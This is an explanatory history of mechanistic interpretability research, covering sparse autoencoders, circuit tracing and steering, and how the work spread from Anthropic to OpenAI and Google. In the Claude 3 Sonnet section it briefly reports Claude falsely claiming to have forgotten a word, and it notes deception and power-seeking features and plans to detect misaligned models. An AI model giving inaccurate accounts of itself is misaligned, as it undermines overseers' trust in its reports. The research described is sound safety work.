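# How Interpretability Research Spread from Anthropic to Other AI Developers

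## What is mechanistic interpretability, and who worked on it before Anthropic?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Its developers design the training process, which sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it uses to compute its output. A person reading these numbers would learn almost nothing about why the model answers as it does.

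Much of the early research on mechanistic interpretability took place inside Google and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, before 2021. Some of the people who did it left to start Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, which made this research a central programme from 2021. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, are two of Anthropic's main rivals. Both later published similar work, but the earlier research at Google and OpenAI makes it too simple to call them Anthropic's followers.

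Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of an older and broader field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than a dozen other organisations, divides that field into three threads. The first is building models that are simple enough to understand by design, such as decision trees. The second is explaining single decisions, for instance by marking the parts of a photograph that most affected the label a model gave it. The third, mechanistic interpretability, is the study of how a model solves a whole class of problems, by looking for machinery that the model reuses across inputs.

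### Neurons, activations and features

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer of 512 neurons turns any input into a list of 512 activations, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions, one for each neuron.

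Sometimes a neuron's activation tracks something that people have a word for. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found such neurons in InceptionV1, a Google network that classifies photographs. Some fire at curves of one orientation, and others at dog heads in any pose. The researchers gave seven kinds of evidence that the curve neurons detect curves. For example, they checked which real photographs made the neurons fire, tested them on artificial curves, and rotated images until one neuron stopped firing and another started. They also set the weights of a small network by hand, following their own account of how the neurons work, and got much the same behaviour. They acknowledged that this evidence didn't fully rule out the neurons occasionally firing at something else.

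They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations that stands for a recognisable concept. A direction is a weighted mix of neurons, so a single neuron is the special case where all the weight is on one neuron. This definition is usable but loose, and five years later Sharkey and colleagues still listed the lack of a satisfying formal definition among the field's main open questions.

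The wider definition was necessary because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires at cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether a shared shape explained this combination and concluded that it did not. They found that the neuron responds to whiskers and eyes, and separately to shiny car fronts. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are a serious obstacle because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

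### Three concepts in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation in the same essay. A neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so later layers can usually separate the two signals.

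An example with two neurons and three concepts shows how the overlap can work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), a paper mostly from Anthropic, showed that an equilateral triangle is the best arrangement for three equally common and equally important concepts. Concepts A, B and C could have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each with length 1 and 120 degrees from the other two. When several concepts are present, the network adds their directions. To read a concept back, it multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, entry by entry, sums the products and applies ReLU.

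| Concepts present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for A, B, C | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, it is recovered perfectly, because its interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each appears independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more coincide in about three inputs out of ten thousand. The table also shows why single neurons become hard to interpret. The first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts,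 so no single label fits it.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data to see whether this arrangement would emerge on its own. A network with two dimensions for five concepts represented only the two most important when most concepts were present in each input. As the concepts became rarer, it represented more of them, arranged in pairs, triangles and pentagons. Networks without the ReLU step never did this. Large models have far more room for overlap, because a space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles. The experiment proves that superposition can happen but does not show how common it is in a commercial model, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

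Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one on-off neuron and four concepts. Exactly one concept is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for a single concept, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its prediction among three words, for an average loss of about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two concepts, the prediction is always split between two words, and the loss falls to about 0.69. Training favors the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings even though no directions overlap. In late 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* went further and argued that neurons are much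 more readable than the field had assumed.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts do overlap, researchers need a way to recover the separate directions. From 2023 the usual tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. Let $x$ be the list of activations from one layer of the model under study. The encoder turns it into a list of coefficients $c$, one for each feature in the dictionary:

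$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b)$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is one feature's direction, with length 1, and $b$ is a list of adjustable constants. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the feature directions, each multiplied by its coefficient:

$$\hat{x} = M^{\top}c$$

Training adjusts $M$ and $b$ to make the following loss as small as possible over a large number of examples:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

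The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is just the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that the researcher picks, since ReLU leaves no negative coefficients.

If the triangle's three features form the dictionary, $b$ is zero, and the layer's activations are $x = (2, 0.3)$, the encoder's raw totals are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU turns these into the coefficients (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). The reconstruction error is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty is 1, for a loss of 1.09. Coefficients of about 2.17 for A and 0.35 for B would reconstruct $x$ exactly, but their penalty alone is 1.26, so the simpler, slightly inaccurate description has the lower loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the exact reconstruction has the lower loss, 0.25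 against 0.29. $\alpha$ therefore determines how much accuracy the researcher gives up for a description with fewer features.

The loss uses sparsity as a stand-in for meaning, so people or other models have to inspect the resulting features afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from sample texts and then use the description to predict where else the feature would be active. One feature, labelled "legal terms and court case references", scored only 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. On average their features scored better than single neurons and several older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last.

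SAEs originated outside Anthropic. *Position* (2025), a paper on their uses, traced the version with this penalty to 2011 work on images. Cunningham and colleagues, at EleutherAI, Apollo Research and other small organisations, posted their results in September 2023, shortly before Bricken and colleagues published Anthropic's on 4 October. A rival that took up SAEs after that autumn could have learned the method from either group.

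### Circuits, probes and steering vectors

A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable step of a computation. Olah and colleagues traced one for dog heads through four layers of InceptionV1. One pathway responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, each suppresses the other, and a later neuron combines them and fires for either. Circuits are appealing because they can be tested. Someone who understands one should be able to predict what will change when they edit a weight. But a circuit of a dozen features covers a tiny part of a network, and describing the whole network would take a great many circuits.

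A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen concept. Alain and Bengio (2016), at the University of Montreal, introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe takes a layer's activations $h$ and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, a weighted sum for each possible label, rescaled so that the results form probabilities. They compared probes to thermometers, because a probe measures the network without altering it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error rate fell almost steadily from 99 per cent for a probe on the raw input to 31 per cent for one near the end of the network. A probe takes little compute to train, but its user has to know in advance what to look for and have labelled examples of it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations,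 but not that the model uses it.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made one by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to one layer while the model processed new text. The model then continued the words "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, mention weddings in more than 90 per cent of its texts, compared with about 2 per cent without it. Steering also lowered one model's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but made its text less fluent. The method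 needs little data and does not change the model's weights, but its effects vary, a problem that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines.

### Google and OpenAI before 2021

Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, did this work first at Google and then at OpenAI. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, another Anthropic co-founder who had worked at both companies, gives the plainest account of this sequence. Amodei warned that his recollections were coloured by what he had seen in person, but he had little reason to exaggerate here, since his account gives two competitors some credit for starting a field for which Anthropic is now better known.

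The main product of the Google years was feature visualisation, which Olah and colleagues described in a 2017 article of that name. The researcher starts with an image of random noise, measures how strongly a chosen neuron responds, changes the pixels slightly to strengthen the response, and repeats this many times. A curve neuron yields a picture full of curves. Everything in the final picture is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives evidence of what causes the neuron to respond, whereas photographs that happen to excite the neuron show only a correlation. *Zoom In*, written after Olah left Google, credits the early explorations of Alex Mordvintsev, a Google researcher, as the basis for all his team's work on InceptionV1.

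In 2018 Olah began trying to use a neural network's weights to work out how its neurons perform their computations. Gabriel Goh extended the work, Nick Cammarata took it to larger circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analysed a family of neurons that respond to the boundary between blurred and detailed areas. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter helped to build the software. The six published *Zoom In* in March 2020, all listing OpenAI as their employer. The essay was part of a series in the online journal Distill. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) described the series in *Thread* as a living document that would gain articles and authors over time, and they invited outsiders to join the project through a public chat channel. Anyone at another company could therefore read the results and talk to the researchers a year before Anthropic was founded.

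In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suspected that different networks develop the same features and circuits. They had found curve neurons in four families of image model, but described their evidence as anecdotal. If the claim holds widely, companies can learn something about their own models from what a competitor publishes about its models. Otherwise, each developer has to repeat most of the work.

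The team divided when Olah, who had led the research, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic. By October 2023 Carter was at Anthropic too and had co-written *Towards Monosemanticity*. Cammarata and Goh, who had done much of the research, appear to have stayed at OpenAI. Both co-wrote "Language models can explain neurons in language models", a 2023 paper on OpenAI's website that *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites. Because OpenAI had its own staff and earlier results to build on, it is hard to treat everything it published afterwards as a response to Anthropic.

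Google's case is less direct, because Olah had worked in Google's own research division while DeepMind was a separate laboratory under the same parent company. The two merged to form Google DeepMind in 2023. *Zoom In* thanks Tom McGrath of DeepMind for pointing out that interpretability resembled a science that had not yet settled on its methods. So at least one DeepMind researcher was thinking about the field's foundations by early 2020 and discussing them with Olah's team. That is weak evidence that DeepMind had a research programme in interpretability. The evidence is stronger only for the claim that Google had employed Olah and published work of this kind years before Anthropic could have set an example.

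### Investment and publication

None of this shows how much Google or OpenAI spent on interpretability. Investment here means the staff, computing power and money a developer devotes to the research, and publication means the papers, code and tools it shares. Outsiders can easily count papers, but companies rarely disclose budgets, so it is tempting to use publication as a measure of investment.

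Publication can lag well behind research. Olah started working on the weights of InceptionV1 in 2018, gave a talk on the ideas in 2019 and published the essay in March 2020, so dating the effort from the essay would place its beginning about two years too late. The same delay can hide a retreat, since a company that disbands a team may go on releasing its finished papers for months. A company can also keep every researcher and publish less, because it has moved them to work on its own products or has decided to keep the results from competitors. A fall in the number of papers is therefore weak evidence of a cut unless departures, reassignments or a smaller computing budget also point to one.

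## What did Anthropic build, and what could others use?

Anthropic's founders extended interpretability research from image classifiers to language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Amodei recalls that in 2021 they developed some of the mathematics and software this required. Over the next four years the team described its methods in detail but kept Claude's weights private, so academics and independent researchers could read about the largest experiments but not check them. Competitors could copy the work using their own language models.

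### Attention heads and toy models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately.

In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, had 96 layers with both parts. For a model with one attention layer, the scores for the next token after position $i$ are

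$$s_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Here $t_j$ records which token is at position $j$, $W_E$ converts a token into numbers in the residual stream, and $W_U$ converts those numbers into a score for every possible next token. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The second term adds the effects of the attention heads, units that work in parallel within a layer. $A^h_{ij}$ is how much attention head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from there. Researchers can therefore study where a head attends separately from what it copies. A single head can learn, for example, that "mind" is likely after "in" if "keep" appeared earlier.

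With two layers, heads can work together. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" then appears again. A head in the first layer records, at the position of "Lovelace", that the preceding token was "Ada". A head in the second layer uses that record to find "Lovelace" and raise its score as the next token. Elhage and colleagues called this second head an induction head and found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Induction heads help to explain how a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. The team had much less success with MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work.

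*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave a possible reason for that difficulty and proposed ways around it. One was to train models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues reported that Anthropic had spent significant time on this and given up because the neurons still had several meanings. Other laboratories could read about this and avoid repeating the experiment.

The other main proposal was to leave the model unchanged and recover its features afterwards with a dictionary. Anthropic's *Toy Models* prompted outsiders, including Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, to begin testing SAEs for this purpose, and their work appeared just before Anthropic's own. Cunningham later joined Anthropic and co-wrote its 2024 paper on SAEs.

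Anthropic's first SAE paper, published in October 2023, studied a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and closely examined an SAE with 4,096 features. Some of its features each corresponded to a single recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The researchers also found that more training data made features easier to interpret, and that they had to reset features that stopped firing during training. They included these lessons in an appendix of advice for people who wanted to train their own SAEs.

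### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether SAEs would work on commercial models, which are far more complex than a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were then using. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and each SAE accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

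In the 34-million-feature dictionary, 65 per cent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest dictionary. That leaves about 12 million that fired, well below the "over 30 million" that Amodei later cited.

Many of the active features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fired at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and at pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another fired at division by zero, at invalid inputs and at a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme code. It did not fire at the same misspelling in an English sentence.

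To test whether a feature affects what Claude writes, the researchers fixed it at an unusually high or low value while the model ran. When they raised the code-error feature, Claude produced an error message for code that had no error. When they lowered it, Claude responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced if it were correct. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of this model, Golden Gate Claude, for 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*. Users could not choose another feature or see any activations.

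The paper also described features for deception, flattery, power-seeking and biological weapons. In one test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have forgotten it, although a model of this kind cannot do that. When they increased the activation of a feature for internal conflict, Claude repeated the word and admitted that it could not forget. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into such features, since a model trained on many stories about liars will represent lying whether or not it lies. They also had no rigorous way to measure how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, which is the crucial measurement for a deception alarm.

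### Why bigger dictionaries need engineers

An SAE needs roughly one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each pair of feature and activation. The 4,096-feature dictionary for the 512-neuron model had about 4 million weights, which fit easily on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most AI developers use. Anthropic has not disclosed the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. If it were 4,096, the largest dictionary would have about 275 billion weights. Storing them at two bytes each would take 550 gigabytes, while an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the period, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more memory than storage, so engineers have to divide the SAE among many chips and synchronize them.

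Choosing the size of a dictionary also takes a lot of compute, because the compute needed for training grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues ran many smaller experiments to measure how the loss fell as compute increased, and used the trend to plan the large runs. A team that skipped these experiments would risk wasting its largest run on a poor combination of settings.

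*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes work on the trillion-parameter open model Kimi K2 Thinking and gives figures for data collection that Anthropic has not published for Claude. Goodfire collected activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year. Goodfire's engineers modified the software that runs the model to reach 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-GPU machine, and ten such machines finished in six hours.

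The training examples then have to be shuffled, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and resemble each other. Strad, a blogger who summarised a recorded discussion among Anthropic's researchers, reports that they were handling petabytes of data and that shuffling it slowed every experiment until they redesigned the process. The mathematics of the SAE had hardly changed since the single-GPU version. The work needed experienced engineers as well as scientists because the difficulty was in the systems engineering.

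Anthropic justified this expense by arguing that a dictionary provides millions of features at once, including some that nobody thought to look for, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples for each concept. In a small comparison, Templeton and colleagues made probes from the same few examples they had used to find features. They could not interpret the probes, and most of the probes failed to steer the model as intended. The test was weak because probes usually have much more data, and the researchers acknowledged that it did not settle which method was better in practice. They also estimated that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training Claude itself, a problem that spending more on the same method would not have solved.

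### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary lists features but doesn't explain how one leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, addressed this with a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder predicts what an MLP layer will output from what goes into it, and therefore describes a step of the computation:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{k}$$

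In layer $\ell$, the encoder reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and produces the feature activations $a^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Features from layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers are combined to give $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the prediction of that layer's MLP output. A feature in layer 3 can therefore contribute directly to the prediction for layer 20, which leaves researchers fewer intermediate steps to follow.

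For a single prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed and draw a graph of the active features. An arrow from one feature to another has a strength equal to the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them. If a Texas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to an Austin feature has a weight of 0.5, the arrow's strength is 2. The strengths of all the arrows entering a feature add up to its input. A pruning program then removes about 90 per cent of the features while keeping roughly 80 per cent of the influence on the answer.

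The best-known graph comes from a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, for which Anthropic trained transcoders with up to 30 million features. It covers a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude's answer became "Sacramento". This experiment is better evidence than the graph because it changes Claude itself, while the graph describes a substitute model built to imitate Claude.

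The imitation is imperfect. In an 18-layer research model, replacing the MLP layers with the best transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged in only half of the test cases. To draw a graph for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back in, which makes the replacement model's outputs match the original's exactly but does not guarantee that the two models reach them in the same way. The method also does not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

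Unusually, Anthropic published estimates of the computing time needed, though for Google's open Gemma 2 models and not for Claude. Training a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one H100, and training one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $630 and $11,500. The largest Haiku run had six times as many features as the second example and used about 16 billion tokens instead of 3 billion. If Haiku had the same width and number of layers as the larger Gemma model, the run would have taken about 120,000 hours and cost about $370,000. This is a rough guide, since Haiku's dimensions are secret and the figure excludes failed runs and salaries. OpenAI or Google could afford even several times that amount, but most university groups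 could not.

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, whose method needed much less compute. Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to Claude's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best setting. That is too rare to make a model's reports about itself reliable, but it is hard to explain as guessing, because the models almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. The same interest in turning activations into words later led to natural language autoencoders, a method in which Anthropic trains Claude to do the translation.

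### What Anthropic shared and what it kept

Besides full papers, the team posted regular updates with early results and minor findings. Anthropic said in one update that it would probably never write papers about some of these results. The updates could still be useful to a competitor. One from April 2024 described how the team trained its SAEs, a month before the Claude 3 Sonnet results appeared.

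In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme published the most usable release, Circuit Tracer, a free software library for making the graphs. Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, a podcast episode with Emmanuel Ameisen, introduced it alongside an interface on the website Neuronpedia, where people can make graphs without their own hardware. The library first supported small open models from Google and Meta. For Gemma, it used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained and released, so Anthropic's tool was useful partly because a rival had published its own models and research.

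Outsiders could confirm that the method worked on these models. In a joint report with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues described the same steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. EleutherAI and Goodfire had also written their own versions of the software, so the papers had enough detail for a competent team to work from. But the circuits in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku, and errors in the transcoders sometimes hid the important steps.

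| Release | Models studied | What outsiders received | What Anthropic kept | What a rival needed to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical framework, December 2021 | Attention-only models with up to two layers | Paper and explanatory videos | Weights of the small models | A few researchers and a small computing budget |
| Toy models of superposition, September 2022 | Tiny networks trained on artificial data | Paper and code | Nothing essential | One computer |
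| *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023 | One-layer language model with 512 neurons | Paper, training advice and a browser showing features from 90 dictionaries | Weights of the model and the SAEs | Public text, a small model and a single GPU for the smaller dictionaries |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Paper, selected and random features, and a 24-hour demonstration | Claude's weights and size, and the full dictionaries | A large model, many GPUs, and engineers to handle the data |
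| Circuit tracing papers, March 2025 | 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Two papers, cost estimates, pruning method and code for the graph interface | Weights of both models and their transcoders | A large model, a substantial computing budget and hours of analysis per prompt |
| Circuit-tracing tools, May 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, later Qwen3 4B | Software library, website and trained transcoders for open models | Transcoders for Claude | A web browser, or one GPU to run the library |
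| Introspection study, October 2025 | Several Claude models, including Opus 4.1 | Paper describing the method and results | Claude's weights and activations | A capable model and access to its activations, but no dictionary |

Templeton and colleagues gave safety and competition as reasons for keeping Claude 3 Sonnet proprietary. They did not report its size, and they removed the units from some graphs. Independent researchers lost more from this secrecy than rival companies did. A dictionary trained on Claude can't be used on GPT-4 or Gemini, so OpenAI and Google would have had to train their own even if Anthropic had released all of Claude's.

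Independent researchers needed Claude's activations to test whether the published features were typical and reliable. A reader of *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a post about the 2024 paper, pointed out that the public could browse 1,000 randomly chosen features from each of the three dictionaries. That is a fair sample for judging how readable the average feature is, but it covers only 3,000 of about 39 million features, and nobody outside Anthropic could run new text through them. In the discussion of Casper's *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024), a commenter noted that independent researchers could do some of the missing tests but "can't run the scaling experiment".

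*Scaling Monosemanticity* mostly applied existing techniques to a larger model, as a commenter on *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity* noted, but competitors could still learn from it. Before the paper came out in May 2024, a company considering a large SAE project couldn't be sure the method would work on a commercial model. Afterwards, it knew that the method would produce readable features and roughly what problems its engineers would face.

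## What did OpenAI build after Anthropic was founded?

OpenAI largely stopped its interpretability research when Olah and Amodei left to start Anthropic. It had a team working on the subject again by 2023. Half the researchers who wrote that team's main study had left by August 2024, but OpenAI still published ambitious work in 2025.

The best evidence that OpenAI's interpretability work largely stopped dates from August 2022. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, wrote that most of the work had ended after the split. Several of Olah's former colleagues had stayed, but most of them had moved to other subjects. A day earlier, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) had named interpretability as one of "two areas OpenAI is currently underinvested in" and asked researchers to apply. OpenAI had some reason to stress the gap because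 it was recruiting, but Hilton's more specific account also supports the claim.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

When OpenAI resumed this work, it focused on automating it. Olah's team had inspected neurons by hand, which was impractical for a language model with hundreds of thousands of them. Cammarata suggested asking GPT-4 to explain the neurons, and William Saunders, who had joined OpenAI in 2021, worked out how to score the explanations.

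*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to, such as similes. Each explanation's score measured how well a language model could predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone.

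Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the study that the vast majority scored poorly, that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did, and that the method worked less well on larger models. An explanation could also be too broad and still score well, as when one covered every use of "stop" for a neuron that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanations also didn't cover what a neuron does to the output. A neuron that fires at full stops might make a capital letter more likely or help to count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both.

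The superposition hypothesis predicts low scores, since a neuron with several unrelated meanings has no short explanation. The scoring method proved more useful than the explanations. Cunningham and colleagues used it that September to compare SAE features with neurons, so OpenAI had contributed to the case for SAEs before it published any work on them. Bills and colleagues also thanked Anthropic's interpretability team for feedback, which means researchers at the two companies were discussing unpublished work.

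### Superalignment and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI moved this research into Superalignment, a new team formed to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed using interpretability to automatically search a trained model's internal computations for signs of trouble. The team also planned to develop better methods of supervision and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests would detect them.

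OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The promise covered all research on controlling superintelligent AI, so it does not show how much was meant for interpretability. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that amount and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. One person said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year.

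Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said it had existed from the start. Leike publicly confirmed the shortage when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The team still produced tools. Saunders recalled in *William S's Shortform* that he managed four people who studied how a model uses its features in context. Their work led to the Transformer Debugger, which OpenAI released in March 2024, a month after he resigned. Mossing, Bills and colleagues described it in *Transformer Debugger* as a way to find the circuits behind a small model's choices. A user might give GPT-2 the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and ask why the model continues with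 "Mary" and not "John". The tool identifies the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contribute to the choice, shows an automatically generated explanation of each and traces the connections between them. The user can then change a component and see whether the answer changes. OpenAI released the tool a year before Anthropic published its circuit tracing papers, although Anthropic's method worked on a much larger model.

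### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

OpenAI's largest SAE study, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), came out on 6 June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's results on Claude 3 Sonnet. That was too soon for it to be a response to those results, but it did build on Anthropic's earlier work, taking the SAE from *Towards Monosemanticity* as the baseline to improve on.

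One flaw in that design was the sparsity penalty, which makes every coefficient too small. In the earlier triangle example, the activations (2, 0.3) call for a coefficient of 2 on feature A. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a coefficient of 1.75 gives a lower loss, about 1.03 instead of 1.09, so training would settle on the less accurate value. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and fixed the number of active features instead, an idea from a 2013 paper by Makhzani and Frey:

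$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest of the encoder's totals and sets the others to zero, which leaves the coefficients $z$. The encoder also subtracts a list of learned constants, $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, from the activations, and the decoder adds them back. In the triangle example, with $k = 1$ and the constants at zero, the totals 2, −0.74 and −1.26 become (2, 0, 0), and no penalty shrinks the 2. Researchers also no longer have to search for the $\alpha$ that gives the sparsity they want. The disadvantage is that every token gets exactly $k$ features, even if a comma needs fewer than a technical term.

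Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead features, those that never fire in 10 million tokens. They set the encoder's initial weights to mirror the decoder's and trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Without these measures, up to 90 per cent of features died in some tests. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, only 7 per cent did. Anthropic's largest dictionary was twice the size, but by the same criterion it had about 12 million working features, compared with about 15 million in OpenAI's.

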